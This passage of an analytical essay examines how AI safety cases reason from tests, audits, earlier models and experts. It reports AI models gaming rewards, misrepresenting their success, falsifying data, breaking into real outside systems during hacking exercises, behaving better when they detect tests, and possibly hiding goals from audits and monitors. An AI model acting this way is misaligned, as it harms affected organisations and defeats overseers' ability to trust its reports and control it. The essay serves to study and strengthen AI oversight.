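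The simulated rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones, but some were much further off. For GPT-5.4, the simulation forecast 1.7 cases of "calculator hacking", a way of gaming the training reward, per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. Most of that error came from differences between the simulated and real software around the model, and little came from changes in what users asked. On average, the simulation was no more accurate than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. It was more accurate mainly where rates had changed a lot.

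Even a perfect sample of use would miss rare behaviour. Before GPT-5.4's results came in, Williams and colleagues registered a prediction that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would appear in ChatGPT at a rate of about 0.003% or more, the lowest rate they thought they could detect. By the rule of three, ruling out that rate takes about 100,000 replies with no instance of the behaviour. A slightly rarer behaviour could still occur nearly 30 times in a million replies.

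Models can behave worse in tests than in use. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) studied how AI agents respond when they meet a warning, restriction or obstacle during a long task. All six models they compared made the right decision less often in safety evaluations than in comparable situations in production. Test results would therefore have overstated the risk from these models. The size of the gap differed between models, which makes it harder to correct for than a known and stable gap.

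Test requests are often not independent, because test authors write variations on a few themes. Suppose the 3,000 requests are 100 rewordings each of 30 basic requests, and the model treats all rewordings of a request alike. The test then amounts to 30 trials, and the bound is about 10% instead of 0.1%.

Users' requests are also not independent, because someone who wants a forbidden answer will try again after a refusal. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests by the company Gray Swan of attacks that hide instructions in material an agent reads. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts at a scenario would succeed was 8.5%, down from 27.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. A developer who knows only the success rate of single attempts cannot tell how likely a persistent attacker is to succeed.

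The assumption of an unchanged system covers the instructions given to the model as well as its weights, since both affect what it does. The UK AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra on difficult simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions did not mention internet access, the model attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. When they ruled it out more explicitly, the model did so in 2 of 500. A safety case that quotes either rate has to specify the instructions used, and the rate may not hold for a customer who writes different ones.

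Finally, testers may miss failures. If they recognise only a share s of them, n clean results support an upper bound on the failure rate of about 3/(s × n). For example, if a grader catches only half of all failures, a bound of 1 in 1,000 becomes 1 in 500.

Some failures are hard to recognise because the model's report hides them. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real sessions with AI coding agents and found that in about 2% of them the agent severely misrepresented its success. In one session, the agent said it had converted a project's integration tests, although it had deleted one that it failed to convert. A user who read only the summary would have counted the session as a success.

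Human checkers can make the same mistake with a grader's output. A researcher who tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 skimmed the runs that an automatic grader had marked as cheating and at first suspected bugs in the grader (peralice, 2026, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*). A closer reading showed that the model had misdescribed its own solutions. If the researcher had stopped at the first reading, real failures would have been recorded as false alarms.

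### Surviving years of use

A low failure rate per request does not ensure a long period without failure. Rushby (2020), in *The Indefeasibility Criterion for Assurance Cases*, explains how aircraft software can nevertheless meet very demanding targets, using a formula from Lorenzo Strigini and Andrey Povyakalo. The probability of getting through n independent uses without failure is

P(survive n uses) = P(no fault) + P(fault) × (1 − f)ⁿ

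where f is the failure rate if the software does contain a fault. Software without faults never fails, so the first term stays the same however large n becomes. The second term shrinks towards zero as n grows. (With n = 1 and a fault that always causes failure, the formula gives the conservative bound for a claim that the system never fails.)

Catastrophic failures in commercial aircraft must be so unlikely that nobody expects one in the operational life of all aircraft of a type, which Rushby puts at between 10⁸ and 10⁹ flights. No test programme can cover that many flights, so engineers check the software against its requirements at each level, aiming for at least 90% confidence that it has no faults. This sets the first term at 0.9.

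Flights without failure provide the assurance still needed in case there is a fault. Strigini and Povyakalo worked out the lowest probability of future operation without failure that is consistent with a given record. According to Rushby, when confidence in the absence of faults exceeds 0.9, even this probability is well above 0.9, provided that more than a tenth of the total uses have already passed without failure. Airlines build up such a record first from tests and test flights and then from regular service, so each stage supports the next.

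Without the first term, when a system certainly has faults, a 90% chance of completing 10⁸ uses without failure requires a failure rate of about one in a billion. By the rule of three, showing this by testing alone takes nearly three billion failure-free trials, almost 30 times the number of uses being predicted. A language model with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 has about a 37% chance of handling 1,000 requests without failure, and less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of handling 10,000.

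A safety case for a learned system can hardly rely on the first term, which applies only if the system has no faults. Rushby counts any departure from the requirements as a fault. The nearest thing to requirements for a language model is its developer's description of how it should behave, and developers already know of departures from it, so the probability that such a model has no faults is zero. For instance, GPT-6 Astra caused an unwanted outcome, such as an unauthorised transaction or a data leak, in 3.4% of runs on OpenAI's deliberately difficult workplace tasks.

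A developer can recover part of the first term by making a narrower claim, for example that the model has no hidden goal for which it would sabotage its users' work. A model without such a goal will not act on one, however often it is used. But nobody can check weights for a hidden goal the way reviewers check software requirements against system requirements, so confidence in the claim must come mostly from tests and partial studies of the model's internal activity. Rushby also notes that if there is 90% confidence that each of ten aircraft types is free of faults, one of them may be expected to have faults. The same applies to a developer who releases ten models with 90% confidence in each.

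### The argument from absence

Safety cases often support claims like the absence of a hidden goal in another way. The argument runs:

- If the model misbehaved, we would have seen it.
- We have not seen it.
- Therefore it does not misbehave.

This argument is deductively valid as written, but its first premise is rarely certain. Weakening that premise to "we would probably have seen it" makes the argument defeasible. Walton calls this pattern the argument from ignorance, and its main critical question is how thorough the search was.

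Bayes's theorem shows how much depends on the answer. Let m be the probability, before an audit, that the model misbehaves, and let d be the probability that the audit detects misbehaviour if it exists. Assume that the audit never raises a false alarm. After a clean audit, the probability that the model misbehaves is

m(1 − d) / [m(1 − d) + (1 − m)]

| Chance that the audit detects misbehaviour | Remaining probability, starting from 10% | Remaining probability, starting from 50% |
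|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.1% | 9.1% |
| 50% | 5.3% | 33.3% |
| 10% | 9.1% | 47.4% |

If an audit would detect only a tenth of misbehaving models, a clean result barely changes the probability that the model misbehaves, however many transcripts the auditors read. A second audit helps if it could catch what the first missed. If each audit has an independent 50% chance of detecting misbehaviour, two clean results reduce a 10% prior probability of misbehaviour to about 2.7%. If both audits look in the same place with the same method, the second may add nothing.

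Auditors can estimate the chance of detection by running their method on known cases. Williams and colleagues did this, showing that their audit would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model in which it first appeared. Such checks tend to overestimate the chance of detection, because the known cases are those that somebody has already detected. This limit matters for the claim in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report about covert capabilities.

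### Anthropic's search for incidents

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations during hacking exercises. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

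Anthropic had found the incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed a model could have reached the internet during a hacking exercise. In a later assessment, it said that the search had missed a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access. Staff came across these in August while assembling material for METR, an independent evaluation organisation. They recorded a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January 2026.

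The argument from absence fails here because its unstated premise, that the scan covered every relevant run, was false. The scan could not detect anything in a transcript it left out, however carefully it handled the rest. An incomplete list of hazards has the same weakness. A reviewer who knew nothing about Claude could have asked how Anthropic knew that the collection of transcripts was complete.

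Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training records and many evaluations unrelated to hacking. The first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those in the second stage. The scan found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

Finding the four incidents again is limited evidence that the method works. A method that detects only 47% of such incidents would still have about a 5% chance of finding all four, and the designers knew about these four when they built the scan. The scan also did not search for every kind of misbehaviour, because its first stage selected for internet access. The assessment does not cover an incident that the UK AI Security Institute reported from its own testing of Claude Mythos 5.

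These numbers can also mislead if the reference class is too broad. Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is a rate of about one in 120 million, but all four occurred in exercises from the same outside partner. When Anthropic built a simulated exercise with a similar misconfiguration and no solution within the permitted scope, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in roughly 30%. Under Pollock's rule, someone about to run such an exercise cannot rely on the figure of one in 120 million. The runs in the four incidents were also not independent, since four of the seven were repeats of one exercise in which Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same target each time.

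A single good outcome can also be luck. In one incident, an internal research model stopped its attack as soon as it realised the systems were real. When Anthropic reran it from points in the same transcript, the model continued the attack in most reruns. Someone who saw only the original transcript might conclude that the model reliably stops.

Anthropic's pre-release tests had not indicated behaviour this severe. The company says those tests had never included a hacking exercise that both mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no intended solution within the exercise's scope. Anthropic has since added one but expects that other gaps remain.

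### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness undercuts the step from good behaviour in tests to good behaviour in use. It also lowers the chance of detection, on which an argument from absence relies. Suppose an audit has a 90% chance of exposing misbehaviour if the model does not recognise the audit, and a 10% chance if it does. If both cases are equally likely, the overall chance of detection is 50%, and a clean audit reduces a 10% prior probability of misbehaviour only to 5.3%.

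Apollo Research reported in *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)* (2025) that GPT-5 showed awareness of an alignment test in 14% of samples. Apollo could not rule out that the model behaved better in its tests than in use. OpenAI researchers Schoen and Nitishinskaya investigated the origin of such awareness in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026). They tracked an earlier model, o3, through a stage of training that aimed only at capabilities. The model's stated awareness on alignment tests rose roughly tenfold, although the training did not include those tests.

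The newest models recognise tests more often. Apollo also examined GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI measured the same model in a simulation of 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses figures from the system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. The table lists these measurements, which are not directly comparable because they use different methods.

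| Model | Setting | Share with signs of awareness |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | Alignment tests, before and after the capabilities training | 2%, then 20.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Simulated coding tasks | 2.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Simulated coding tasks | 9.6% |
| Several models | The original coding tasks | 0.76% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo's tests, at the two highest reasoning settings | 41.1% and 50.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic's automated audit | 32% |
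| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Anthropic's automated audit | 43% |

Most of these figures count only awareness that a model puts into words. Anthropic's figures also draw on readings of the model's internal activity, and they count a transcript when a judge links the awareness to a concrete choice. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026) continues the trend. According to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), it reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra.

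Laboratories have become more cautious about test results that show little or no misbehaviour. In one test, OpenAI gave models extremely hard hacking problems with a tempting shortcut that was out of bounds. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the shortcut in 55.4% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none. OpenAI states that Astra's result does not establish that it would respect every boundary in real settings. Apollo found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task. Because Astra was often aware of being tested and the time for testing was short, Apollo does not regard such low rates as substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction.

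Apollo's caution about "either direction" matters because evaluation awareness also weakens evidence of bad behaviour. In the UK AI Security Institute's hacking exercises, Astra often considered whether the environment was simulated, and sometimes correctly identified flaws in the simulation. If it attacks outside targets only when it correctly believes they are fake, the attacks are much weaker evidence of what it would do to real ones. But a model can be wrong about this. In the incidents Anthropic disclosed, Mythos 5 repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation while it was acting on real systems. Anthropic at first took these statements to reflect what the model believed, but later concluded that its reasoning was biased towards concluding that it was in a simulation.

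How much evidence is lost depends on how a model recognises tests, as well as on how many it recognises. Suppose it recognises half of the 3,000 requests as tests, roughly at random. The other 1,500 still count, and if they are otherwise like real use, the bound rises only from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 500. If the model instead recognises something that all tests share and real requests lack, none of the 3,000 supports a bound on its behaviour in use.

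### Does awareness change behaviour?

A model's recognition that it is being tested matters only if the model acts on it, and correlations are weak evidence of whether it does. Apollo found that GPT-5 was less deceptive overall in samples where it mentioned being tested for alignment, but this was because some test environments produced both more awareness and less deception. Within single environments, Apollo found no consistent relationship, and it no longer treats the overall correlation as clear evidence that awareness made GPT-5 more honest.

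Experiments can do better by changing what the model believes. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes one from Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Researchers suppressed internal features associated with fake or suspicious content. The model then much less often mentioned being tested, and it misbehaved more, as one would expect if recognising tests had been improving its behaviour. Suppressing features may affect a model in other ways, so the experiment does not perfectly isolate the effect of awareness.

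A simpler experiment is to tell the model that it is in a test. Hsu and Arnesen found that this made no significant difference to how agents performed, but that telling them what the evaluation was measuring made a large difference. Giving agents the correct objective moved the results in the opposite direction from giving them an incorrect one, and the gap between tests and production was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong objective. So an agent may do badly in a safety test because it has misunderstood what the testers want, which would explain why the six models did worse in tests than in production.

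The researcher peralice got a different result by adding one line to a task with a tempting shortcut, telling the model that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The experiment took only a couple of days and used one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. The result is compatible with Hsu and Arnesen's finding, because the added line reveals that the task is a test and also hints at what it measures. The difference between the two Claude models matters most for a safety case, because evidence that one model ignores such cues does not show that its successor will.

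Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2 lacks this kind of evidence, in cheema's view. According to the post, the card reports how often awareness shaped a choice but gives almost no estimate of whether it made the choices better or worse, or by how much. Without that estimate, a reader cannot tell how far to adjust the card's other results.

### Attempts to repair the inference

One remedy is to make tests harder to distinguish from real use. Williams and colleagues' simulation starts from real conversations, and models in it showed awareness of being tested at rates much closer to those in production than traditional tests produced. The method is less convincing for agents, because another model has to simulate the responses of files, websites and other software. When OpenAI asked a judge model to pick the real run from pairs of real and simulated coding tasks, it chose the simulated run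 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it could not tell them apart. GPT-6 Astra showed awareness in the simulation about 13 times as often as models had in the original work. On a broader measure, which counts any reasoning about grading or oversight, OpenAI found almost identical rates in simulation and production.

Another option is to discard the tasks that the model recognised as tests. In the simulation, GPT-6 Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without asking, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol, a 53% reduction. When OpenAI left out every task on which either model had mentioned being tested, the reduction was about 57%. This counts against the suggestion that stated awareness produced the improvement, but the method cannot exclude tasks that a model recognised as tests without saying so.

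Schoen and Nitishinskaya explain why that possibility is hard to dismiss. In one test environment, o3's reasoning about grading and oversight appeared in 54.9% of samples at the end of capabilities training and 2.7% in the released version, while its rate of misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. They could not yet tell whether further training had taught the model to behave well for good reasons or only to stop putting such reasoning into words.

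Developers can also write tests based on past failures. OpenAI did this after incidents with a model built for long tasks, and reports that improving the model's results on these tests led to safer behaviour in production. This link between tests and use is the backing that Toulmin's model requires. It supports using such tests for the kinds of failure they were based on, but gives less reason to trust them for new kinds.

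A more ambitious aim is to train models to behave the same whether or not they think someone is testing them. Anthropic asks this of Claude in the constitution it uses in training. If the training worked, the developer could restore the premise that the model behaves the same way in tests and in use, even if the model recognised the tests. But tests alone cannot establish that premise, because the developer would also need to observe the model in use.

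Monitoring after release provides those observations from actual use, but it comes too late to inform the decision to release, and it still depends on recognising failures. Anthropic ran several of its monitors on the transcripts of the three incidents it had studied in depth. Its new live monitors reliably detected the behaviour, but a monitor that reviews the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, the most serious of the three.

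OpenAI points out that outside evaluators generally cannot see the most useful data on how a model behaves, because real conversations are private. As a substitute, Williams and colleagues tried their simulation on WildChat, a public collection of conversations. The forecasts from WildChat were weaker than those from OpenAI's own data but still informative.

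## Arguments from analogy: earlier models, research models and other industries

Before releasing a new model, a developer has little or no record of how it behaves in public use, but usually has such a record for earlier models. An argument from analogy carries a conclusion over from a familiar case, the source, to a new one, the target. Walton (2014), in *Argumentation Schemes for Argument from Analogy*, sets out the scheme:

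- The source case is similar to the target case.
- A is true in the source case.
- Therefore A is true in the target case.

His critical questions are whether the cases differ in ways that weaken the similarity, whether A holds in the source, and whether another similar case had a different outcome. Suppose a developer argues that a new model will keep customers' passwords secret because its predecessor did. A critic could reply that only the new model can browse the web, or that nobody checked the predecessor's logs for leaks. The critic could also offer a counter-analogy, such as a third model with much the same training that leaked passwords.

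### Why counting similarities is not enough

John Stuart Mill proposed that if two things agree in nine of their ten known properties, the probability that they agree in any further one is 0.9. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) objects that nobody can say how many properties a thing has. "Trained on text", for example, might count as one property or as thousands. It also objects that the known properties are not a random sample, because people who favour an analogy list the similarities and its critics list the differences.

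Even an agreed count of similarities would not show which conclusions transfer. In *A Logical Approach to Reasoning by Analogy*, Davies and Russell imagine that Bob and John both own 1982 Ford Mustangs of the same design. If John's car is worth $3,500, Bob's probably is too, but if John's car is red, Bob's may well be another colour. The cars are equally similar in both arguments, but the first is stronger because a car's make, model, year and condition largely determine its price and do not determine its colour.

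Additional similarity can even weaken an argument from analogy. For example, microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that simple life might exist on Mars. Mars today resembles Antarctica more closely than it did 3.5 billion years ago, when it was warmer, but the argument is stronger for ancient Mars because cold hinders life.

The philosopher Mary Hesse therefore required a causal link, in the source, between the shared features and the feature to be transferred. This is probably too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with electricity in the laboratory and predicted that pointed metal would attract lightning too, although he knew of no causal link between those properties and the attraction. Paul Bartha's looser conditions require a clear connection of some kind in the source, and no critical difference that would stop the same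 connection from holding in the target. In the password example, the analogy would be stronger if both models had been through the same training against revealing passwords, but the fact that both write good French would hardly matter.

### Making the analogy deductive

A deductivist can make an argument from analogy valid by adding the premise that systems alike in respects R behave alike. Davies and Russell call this kind of premise a determination rule. In its simplest form, the rule is that either everything with R has property A or nothing with R does. Inspecting the source shows which is true, and the conclusion about the target follows.

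The stronger premise "everything with R has A" would also make the argument valid, but it would make the source redundant, because the conclusion would follow from that premise and the fact that the target has R. A determination rule avoids this. For example, people can know that make, model, year and condition determine a car's price without knowing the price of any car.

The difficulty is finding a determination rule that is true. Medical researchers test drugs on animals partly because they do not know all the factors that affect how a drug works. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that defending such a rule is at least as hard as defending the original analogy.

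With learned systems, the choice of R creates a dilemma. If R includes all the training code, all the data and every random choice, the rule is about as reliable as any, since a program's input determines its output, but only an exact copy of the earlier model has R. If R means "trained by the same company with broadly similar methods", the new model has R but the rule is doubtful. For instance, Claude Fable 5.2 and its predecessor reacted very differently when peralice told them that a task was part of a benchmark.

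A developer could instead use the weaker premise that models with similar training usually behave alike. *Determination, uniformity, and relevance* (1988) defines a statistical counterpart of the determination rule, called uniformity, for arguments of this kind. This premise is easier to believe, but applying it to a particular model is again a defeasible step. The deductive form does at least require the safety case author to state what R is.

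### From earlier models to a new one

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* of February 2026 concludes that there is a "very low but not negligible" risk that Claude Opus 4.6 will act on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. Part of Anthropic's case is that the model has no "dangerous coherent misaligned goals", meaning goals that it would pursue consistently across many situations and that could lead to serious sabotage. An audit of the model found no evidence of such goals, and Anthropic argues that the model could not have hidden them. Anthropic also has a prior expectation that any model it trains in the near future by its current standard practices is "relatively unlikely" to have such goals.

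The claim about prior expectations depends heavily on an analogy with Claude Opus 4.5 and other earlier models:

1. People have used the earlier models widely, including for high-stakes work, and would probably have seen warning signs if any of them had pursued such goals.
2. Nobody has seen such signs, so the earlier models probably lack such goals.
3. Opus 4.6 is similar to Opus 4.5 in its training and capabilities.
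4. Therefore Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to have such goals.

The first two steps are an argument from absence, and they address Walton's question of whether the conclusion holds in the source. They look somewhat weaker now that Anthropic has belatedly discovered the January 2026 break-in by an early version of Opus 4.6. The incident shows that serious behaviour could go unnoticed for months, although it did not involve Opus 4.5 and is not evidence of a coherent goal.

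Anthropic also gives a causal reason for the conclusion to transfer. In reinforcement learning, a model is rewarded for doing tasks well, and Anthropic thinks its tasks are too narrow to reward seeking power. To check this, it had Opus 4.5 score each set of tasks from 0 to 100 for incentives to seek power, and no set scored above 18. A causal reason supports the analogy better than further similarities would, because it concerns how dangerous goals might arise.

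Anthropic is explicit that the argument does not work for every future model. It needs a predecessor with similar training that is not dramatically less capable and has shown no significant warning signs. Even then, someone who tampered with the training data could change a model's goals without any visible change in method. Anthropic also lists findings that would count against applying its reasoning to later models, including these:

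| Assumption | Finding that would call it into question |
|---|---|
| Progress is gradual | A new model has at least five times as much reinforcement learning as the last one, or gains from earlier training equal to a fivefold increase in computing |
| New abilities do not defeat the audit | A new model's reasoning improves by as much as in three months of progress in early 2025 |
| The audit can find dangerous goals | Researchers build a model of similar capability that gets past every audit method and could still carry out serious sabotage |

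These are prepared answers to the critical question about relevant differences. They are useful because outsiders can hold Anthropic to them, but the numbers are matters of judgement, because nobody has measured how much training can increase before a model's goals change.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) accepts the claim about prior expectations and rates the reasoning for it as sufficient. But METR had also seen confidential details of how training differed between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and it considered the changes plausibly large enough that Opus 4.5's behaviour could not give strong assurance about Opus 4.6.

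METR's own tests gave weak evidence that Opus 4.6 cheats more often than Opus 4.5. While measuring how long a task each model could complete, METR found 5 runs in which Opus 4.5 cheated and 19 in which Opus 4.6 did. On another set of long programming tasks, Opus 4.6 cheated in more than 10% of runs, probably over twice the rate of Opus 4.5. METR warns that neither comparison was rigorous. Anthropic's figures showed no significant rise in such behaviour, apart from a moderate increase in overeager actions when the model used a computer through its graphical interface.

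When capability has grown, whether similar training still supports the inference depends on the conclusion. The argument about incentives can survive moderate growth, unless the more capable model finds ways to gain reward through power that its predecessor could not. Anthropic also argues that because Opus 4.5 was bad at scheming subtly, even when testers tried to make it scheme, Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to deceive all its tests. That conclusion is about capability, so any growth in capability is a relevant difference. In one evaluation, Opus 4.6 was significantly better than earlier models at carrying out suspicious side tasks unnoticed when told to, although Anthropic later told METR that the experiment had flaws and had probably overstated the model's ability. METR was "uncertain" about the claim that Opus 4.6 could not hide misaligned goals.

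Each model's record becomes the source for an argument about the next, as in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, so small differences can also add up over several generations. Developers can avoid this build-up by collecting new evidence about each model in use. But a model that is better at deception leaves fewer warning signs, so an equally clean record supports a weaker conclusion.

METR says it would have been less confident in its overall verdict if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. This track record is direct evidence about Opus 4.6, so it needs no analogy, but Anthropic could not have had it when it decided to release the model.

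### From models trained to misbehave

Anthropic's researchers have also deliberately trained models to misbehave. They call them model organisms, after the species that biologists study in the laboratory. Anthropic draws on three results:

- In a study of how cheating on training tasks can lead to wider misbehaviour, the model sometimes behaved unacceptably, but not in the same way from one setting to another. It had a general tendency to misbehave rather than a goal.
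- Models trained to lie about certain kinds of information readily admitted it when pressed.
- Researchers used heavy-handed methods to give a model a hidden objective. It readily confessed the objective until they gave it intensive further training not to.

Anthropic infers that small departures from its normal training are unlikely to produce a coherent, well-hidden goal by accident, because people find it so hard to produce one on purpose.

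The research models were mostly versions from Claude Haiku 3.5 to Claude Sonnet 4, which are less capable than Opus 4.6. Anthropic points this out and calls the results only "some evidence". The researchers also tried a limited number of methods, while normal training exposes a model to many pressures that nobody chose for their effect on its goals. A model might therefore acquire a goal in a way that no experiment has tested.

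The confessions may not transfer either. Researchers trained the model with the hidden objective to stop confessing, and normal training might unintentionally have a similar effect. METR suggests that a model deciding whether to cheat could earn more reward by reasoning in a form that monitors cannot read, because a developer alerted to the cheating might change the training.

Research models are better evidence about what is possible. If one of them gets past every audit, it follows deductively that a model can get past every audit, which is why such a result appears in Anthropic's list. Failing to build such a model shows only that the methods people tried did not work. In both cases, any conclusion about what normal training produces requires a further argument from analogy.

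Medicine uses similar analogies but can often check them. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann noticed that a new compound, meperidine, made the tails of mice curl in a way he had seen only with morphine. He guessed it might also have morphine's narcotic effects, and tests on other animals and eventually on people showed it was an effective painkiller. Anthropic, by contrast, had found no ordinary model with a coherent hidden goal, so it could not check the lessons of its research models against one.

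### From people to AI systems

Developers often judge whether a model is dangerous by comparing it with people. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) examines such a comparison in a trial safety case published in August. In the safety case, an imaginary robotics company wants a coding agent based on Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 to write software for robots that work alongside people. The danger is that the agent might scheme, that is, covertly pursue an aim that conflicts with the company's.

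The team began with an argument from Google DeepMind's own safety case. Leaving out a second strand, about whether the model understands its situation, it runs roughly as follows:

1. People under normal oversight cannot cause unacceptable harm unless they are as stealthy as the best humans.
2. "AIs are similar to humans in the relevant ways."
3. So an AI agent under such oversight cannot cause unacceptable harm without that level of stealth.
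4. Tests indicate that the agent does not have it.
5. Therefore the agent cannot cause unacceptable harm by scheming.

The second premise is the deductivist's added premise with R left blank, since it does not specify the relevant ways. The defeaters the team collected suggest what R might include. An AI system may use strategies that no human would, so a human-level threshold may understate the risk, and the team knew of no better threshold. The agent also has more opportunities to act than an employee, may act faster than its overseers can respond, and might try huge numbers of options without understanding any of them. The team added that the claim about people was itself "an intuitive analogy and not evidence".

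An AI agent can be more likely than an employee to get a harmful change past review because it has more opportunities to try. Suppose each has a 1% chance of success on each attempt, and reviewers mistake the failed attempts for ordinary bugs. An employee who tries ten times has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once, while an agent that tries a thousand times is almost certain to succeed.

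The human scores also varied too much for the results to be robust, and on two of the five tasks the comparison between model and human gave the opposite result.

Barrett and colleagues responded by relying less on what the agent cannot do and more on controls over what it does. They describe an adversary that writes code at least as well as the company's best reviewer, can read the entire review process, and can spread an attack over any number of code changes. The company would plant harmful changes and measure how many its controls prevent or catch. It has not yet gathered this evidence, so the case can support only a decision to fund more work, not to deploy the agent. The new argument still relies on an analogy between planted changes and those a scheming agent would make, but engineers can test this analogy by planting new kinds of changes, and it does not require AI systems to behave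 like people.

The comparison with people was still useful for finding hazards. The team read guidance from Britain's National Protective Security Authority on employees who turn against their organisation, and noticed risks missing from their draft, such as an AI agent influencing staff or helping a malicious outsider gain access to company data. An analogy can suggest risks to investigate without being strong enough to support a conclusion.

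### From other industries to AI

The case for using safety cases in AI at all is partly an argument from analogy. Feakins and colleagues find it in two early proposals, by Clymer and colleagues and by Buhl and colleagues, and reconstruct it in four parts:

- *Fact:* Safety-critical industries have used safety cases.
- *Premise:* Those industries offer useful techniques that can carry over to the most capable AI systems.
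- *Conclusion:* Developers should use safety cases for those systems.
- *Condition:* If no relevant techniques do carry over, the premise no longer supports the conclusion.

Walton's question about the source case is already hard to answer, because Habli and colleagues concede that there is no conclusive evidence that safety cases work. The Nimrod aircraft is a counter-analogy, since its safety case missed the danger.

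Feakins and colleagues think AI researchers have adopted the name and diagrams of safety cases but too little of the process behind them. In established practice, engineers identify hazards, assess and reduce the risks throughout development, and use the safety case to explain and justify what they did. One AI proposal would turn safety arguments into the kind of fixed standards that safety cases replaced. Another would give the first stage of training its own safety case, separating it from later stages that affect the same risks.

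The condition, read literally, does not defeat the argument, because Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that every AI paper they surveyed borrows something from safety engineering. Their criticism needs the stronger condition that the techniques which made safety cases useful in other industries must carry over to AI. This is Bartha's requirement of a connection in the source domain. The requirement is reasonable but hard to apply, because the evidence that safety cases work is weak, and the evidence about which parts of the method make them work is even weaker.

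The AI safety research that Feakins and colleagues criticise predates their paper but, as they report it, suggests the reply that the missing parts are work still to be done in a new field. Clymer and colleagues say that they chose to focus on deployment decisions, and that their framework could be adapted to decisions about whether to continue training. Hilton and colleagues discuss steps during development and ask how far current training encourages deception. Feakins and colleagues answer that the discussion of development is too thin, and that a developer who leaves it until later will have missed the decisions that make a system safe.

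Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, is more sceptical of safety cases in general. He thinks they make people reason worse and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case requires developers to do this, and that his criticism applies only to safety cases written to confirm a decision.

If the analogy with other industries failed, that would undercut only one argument for AI safety cases. Developers might still have good reason to write down their claims and evidence in a form that others can challenge.

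The robotics trial is slight evidence that some of the older methods carry over. Safety engineers normally list the possible routes to harm before arguing that a system is safe. When Barrett and colleagues compared Google DeepMind's argument with this practice, they found that the company had not shown that every route to harm requires stealth. They also recommend a practice from the rail and car industries, whose suppliers state the conditions under which a component is safe to use. Google DeepMind's argument assumed the company's internal oversight, which a customer who buys the model does not get.

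## Arguments from authority: experts, outside reviewers and AI advisers

Much of the evidence behind an AI safety case is confidential, and much of the rest is too technical for most readers to judge. They have to rely on someone who has seen the evidence and understands it, such as the developer's staff, an outside reviewer or another AI system. Walton's scheme for argument from expert opinion runs:

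- E is an expert in the field that statement A belongs to.
- E asserts that A is true.
- Therefore A is true.

Walton gives it six critical questions, which also apply to an outside review of a safety case.

| Topic | Critical question | For an outside review |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | How credible is E as an expert? | Has the reviewer found real faults before? |
| Field | Is E an expert in the field that A belongs to? | Does someone who tests coding agents also understand biological weapons? |
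| Opinion | What did E assert that implies A? | Did the reviewer endorse the developer's argument or only its conclusion? |
| Trustworthiness | Is E personally reliable? | Who pays the reviewer, and who can change the text? |
| Consistency | Do other experts agree? | Has anyone else seen the same evidence? |
| Evidence | Does E's assertion rest on evidence? | What did the developer let the reviewer see? |

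### When deference is reasonable

Accepting a statement because an expert makes it is most reasonable when the reader cannot check the evidence but can check the expert's record. Anyone can compare a weather forecaster's predictions with the weather, but the record of someone who reviews catastrophic risks is much harder to check. Suppose a reviewer approves ten models as each having less than a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, and none of them causes one. If the true chance was 10% for each model, there was still a 35% probability that none would. Readers can learn more from smaller tests, such as whether the reviewer's questions have exposed mistakes.

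The scheme is not deductively valid, because an expert can be wrong about a matter within their own field. As Wehr argued about the forensic witness, a valid version needs only a premise about this expert and this statement: if E asserts A, then A is true. When a reviewer reports that the risk from a model is low, that premise follows from three narrower ones:

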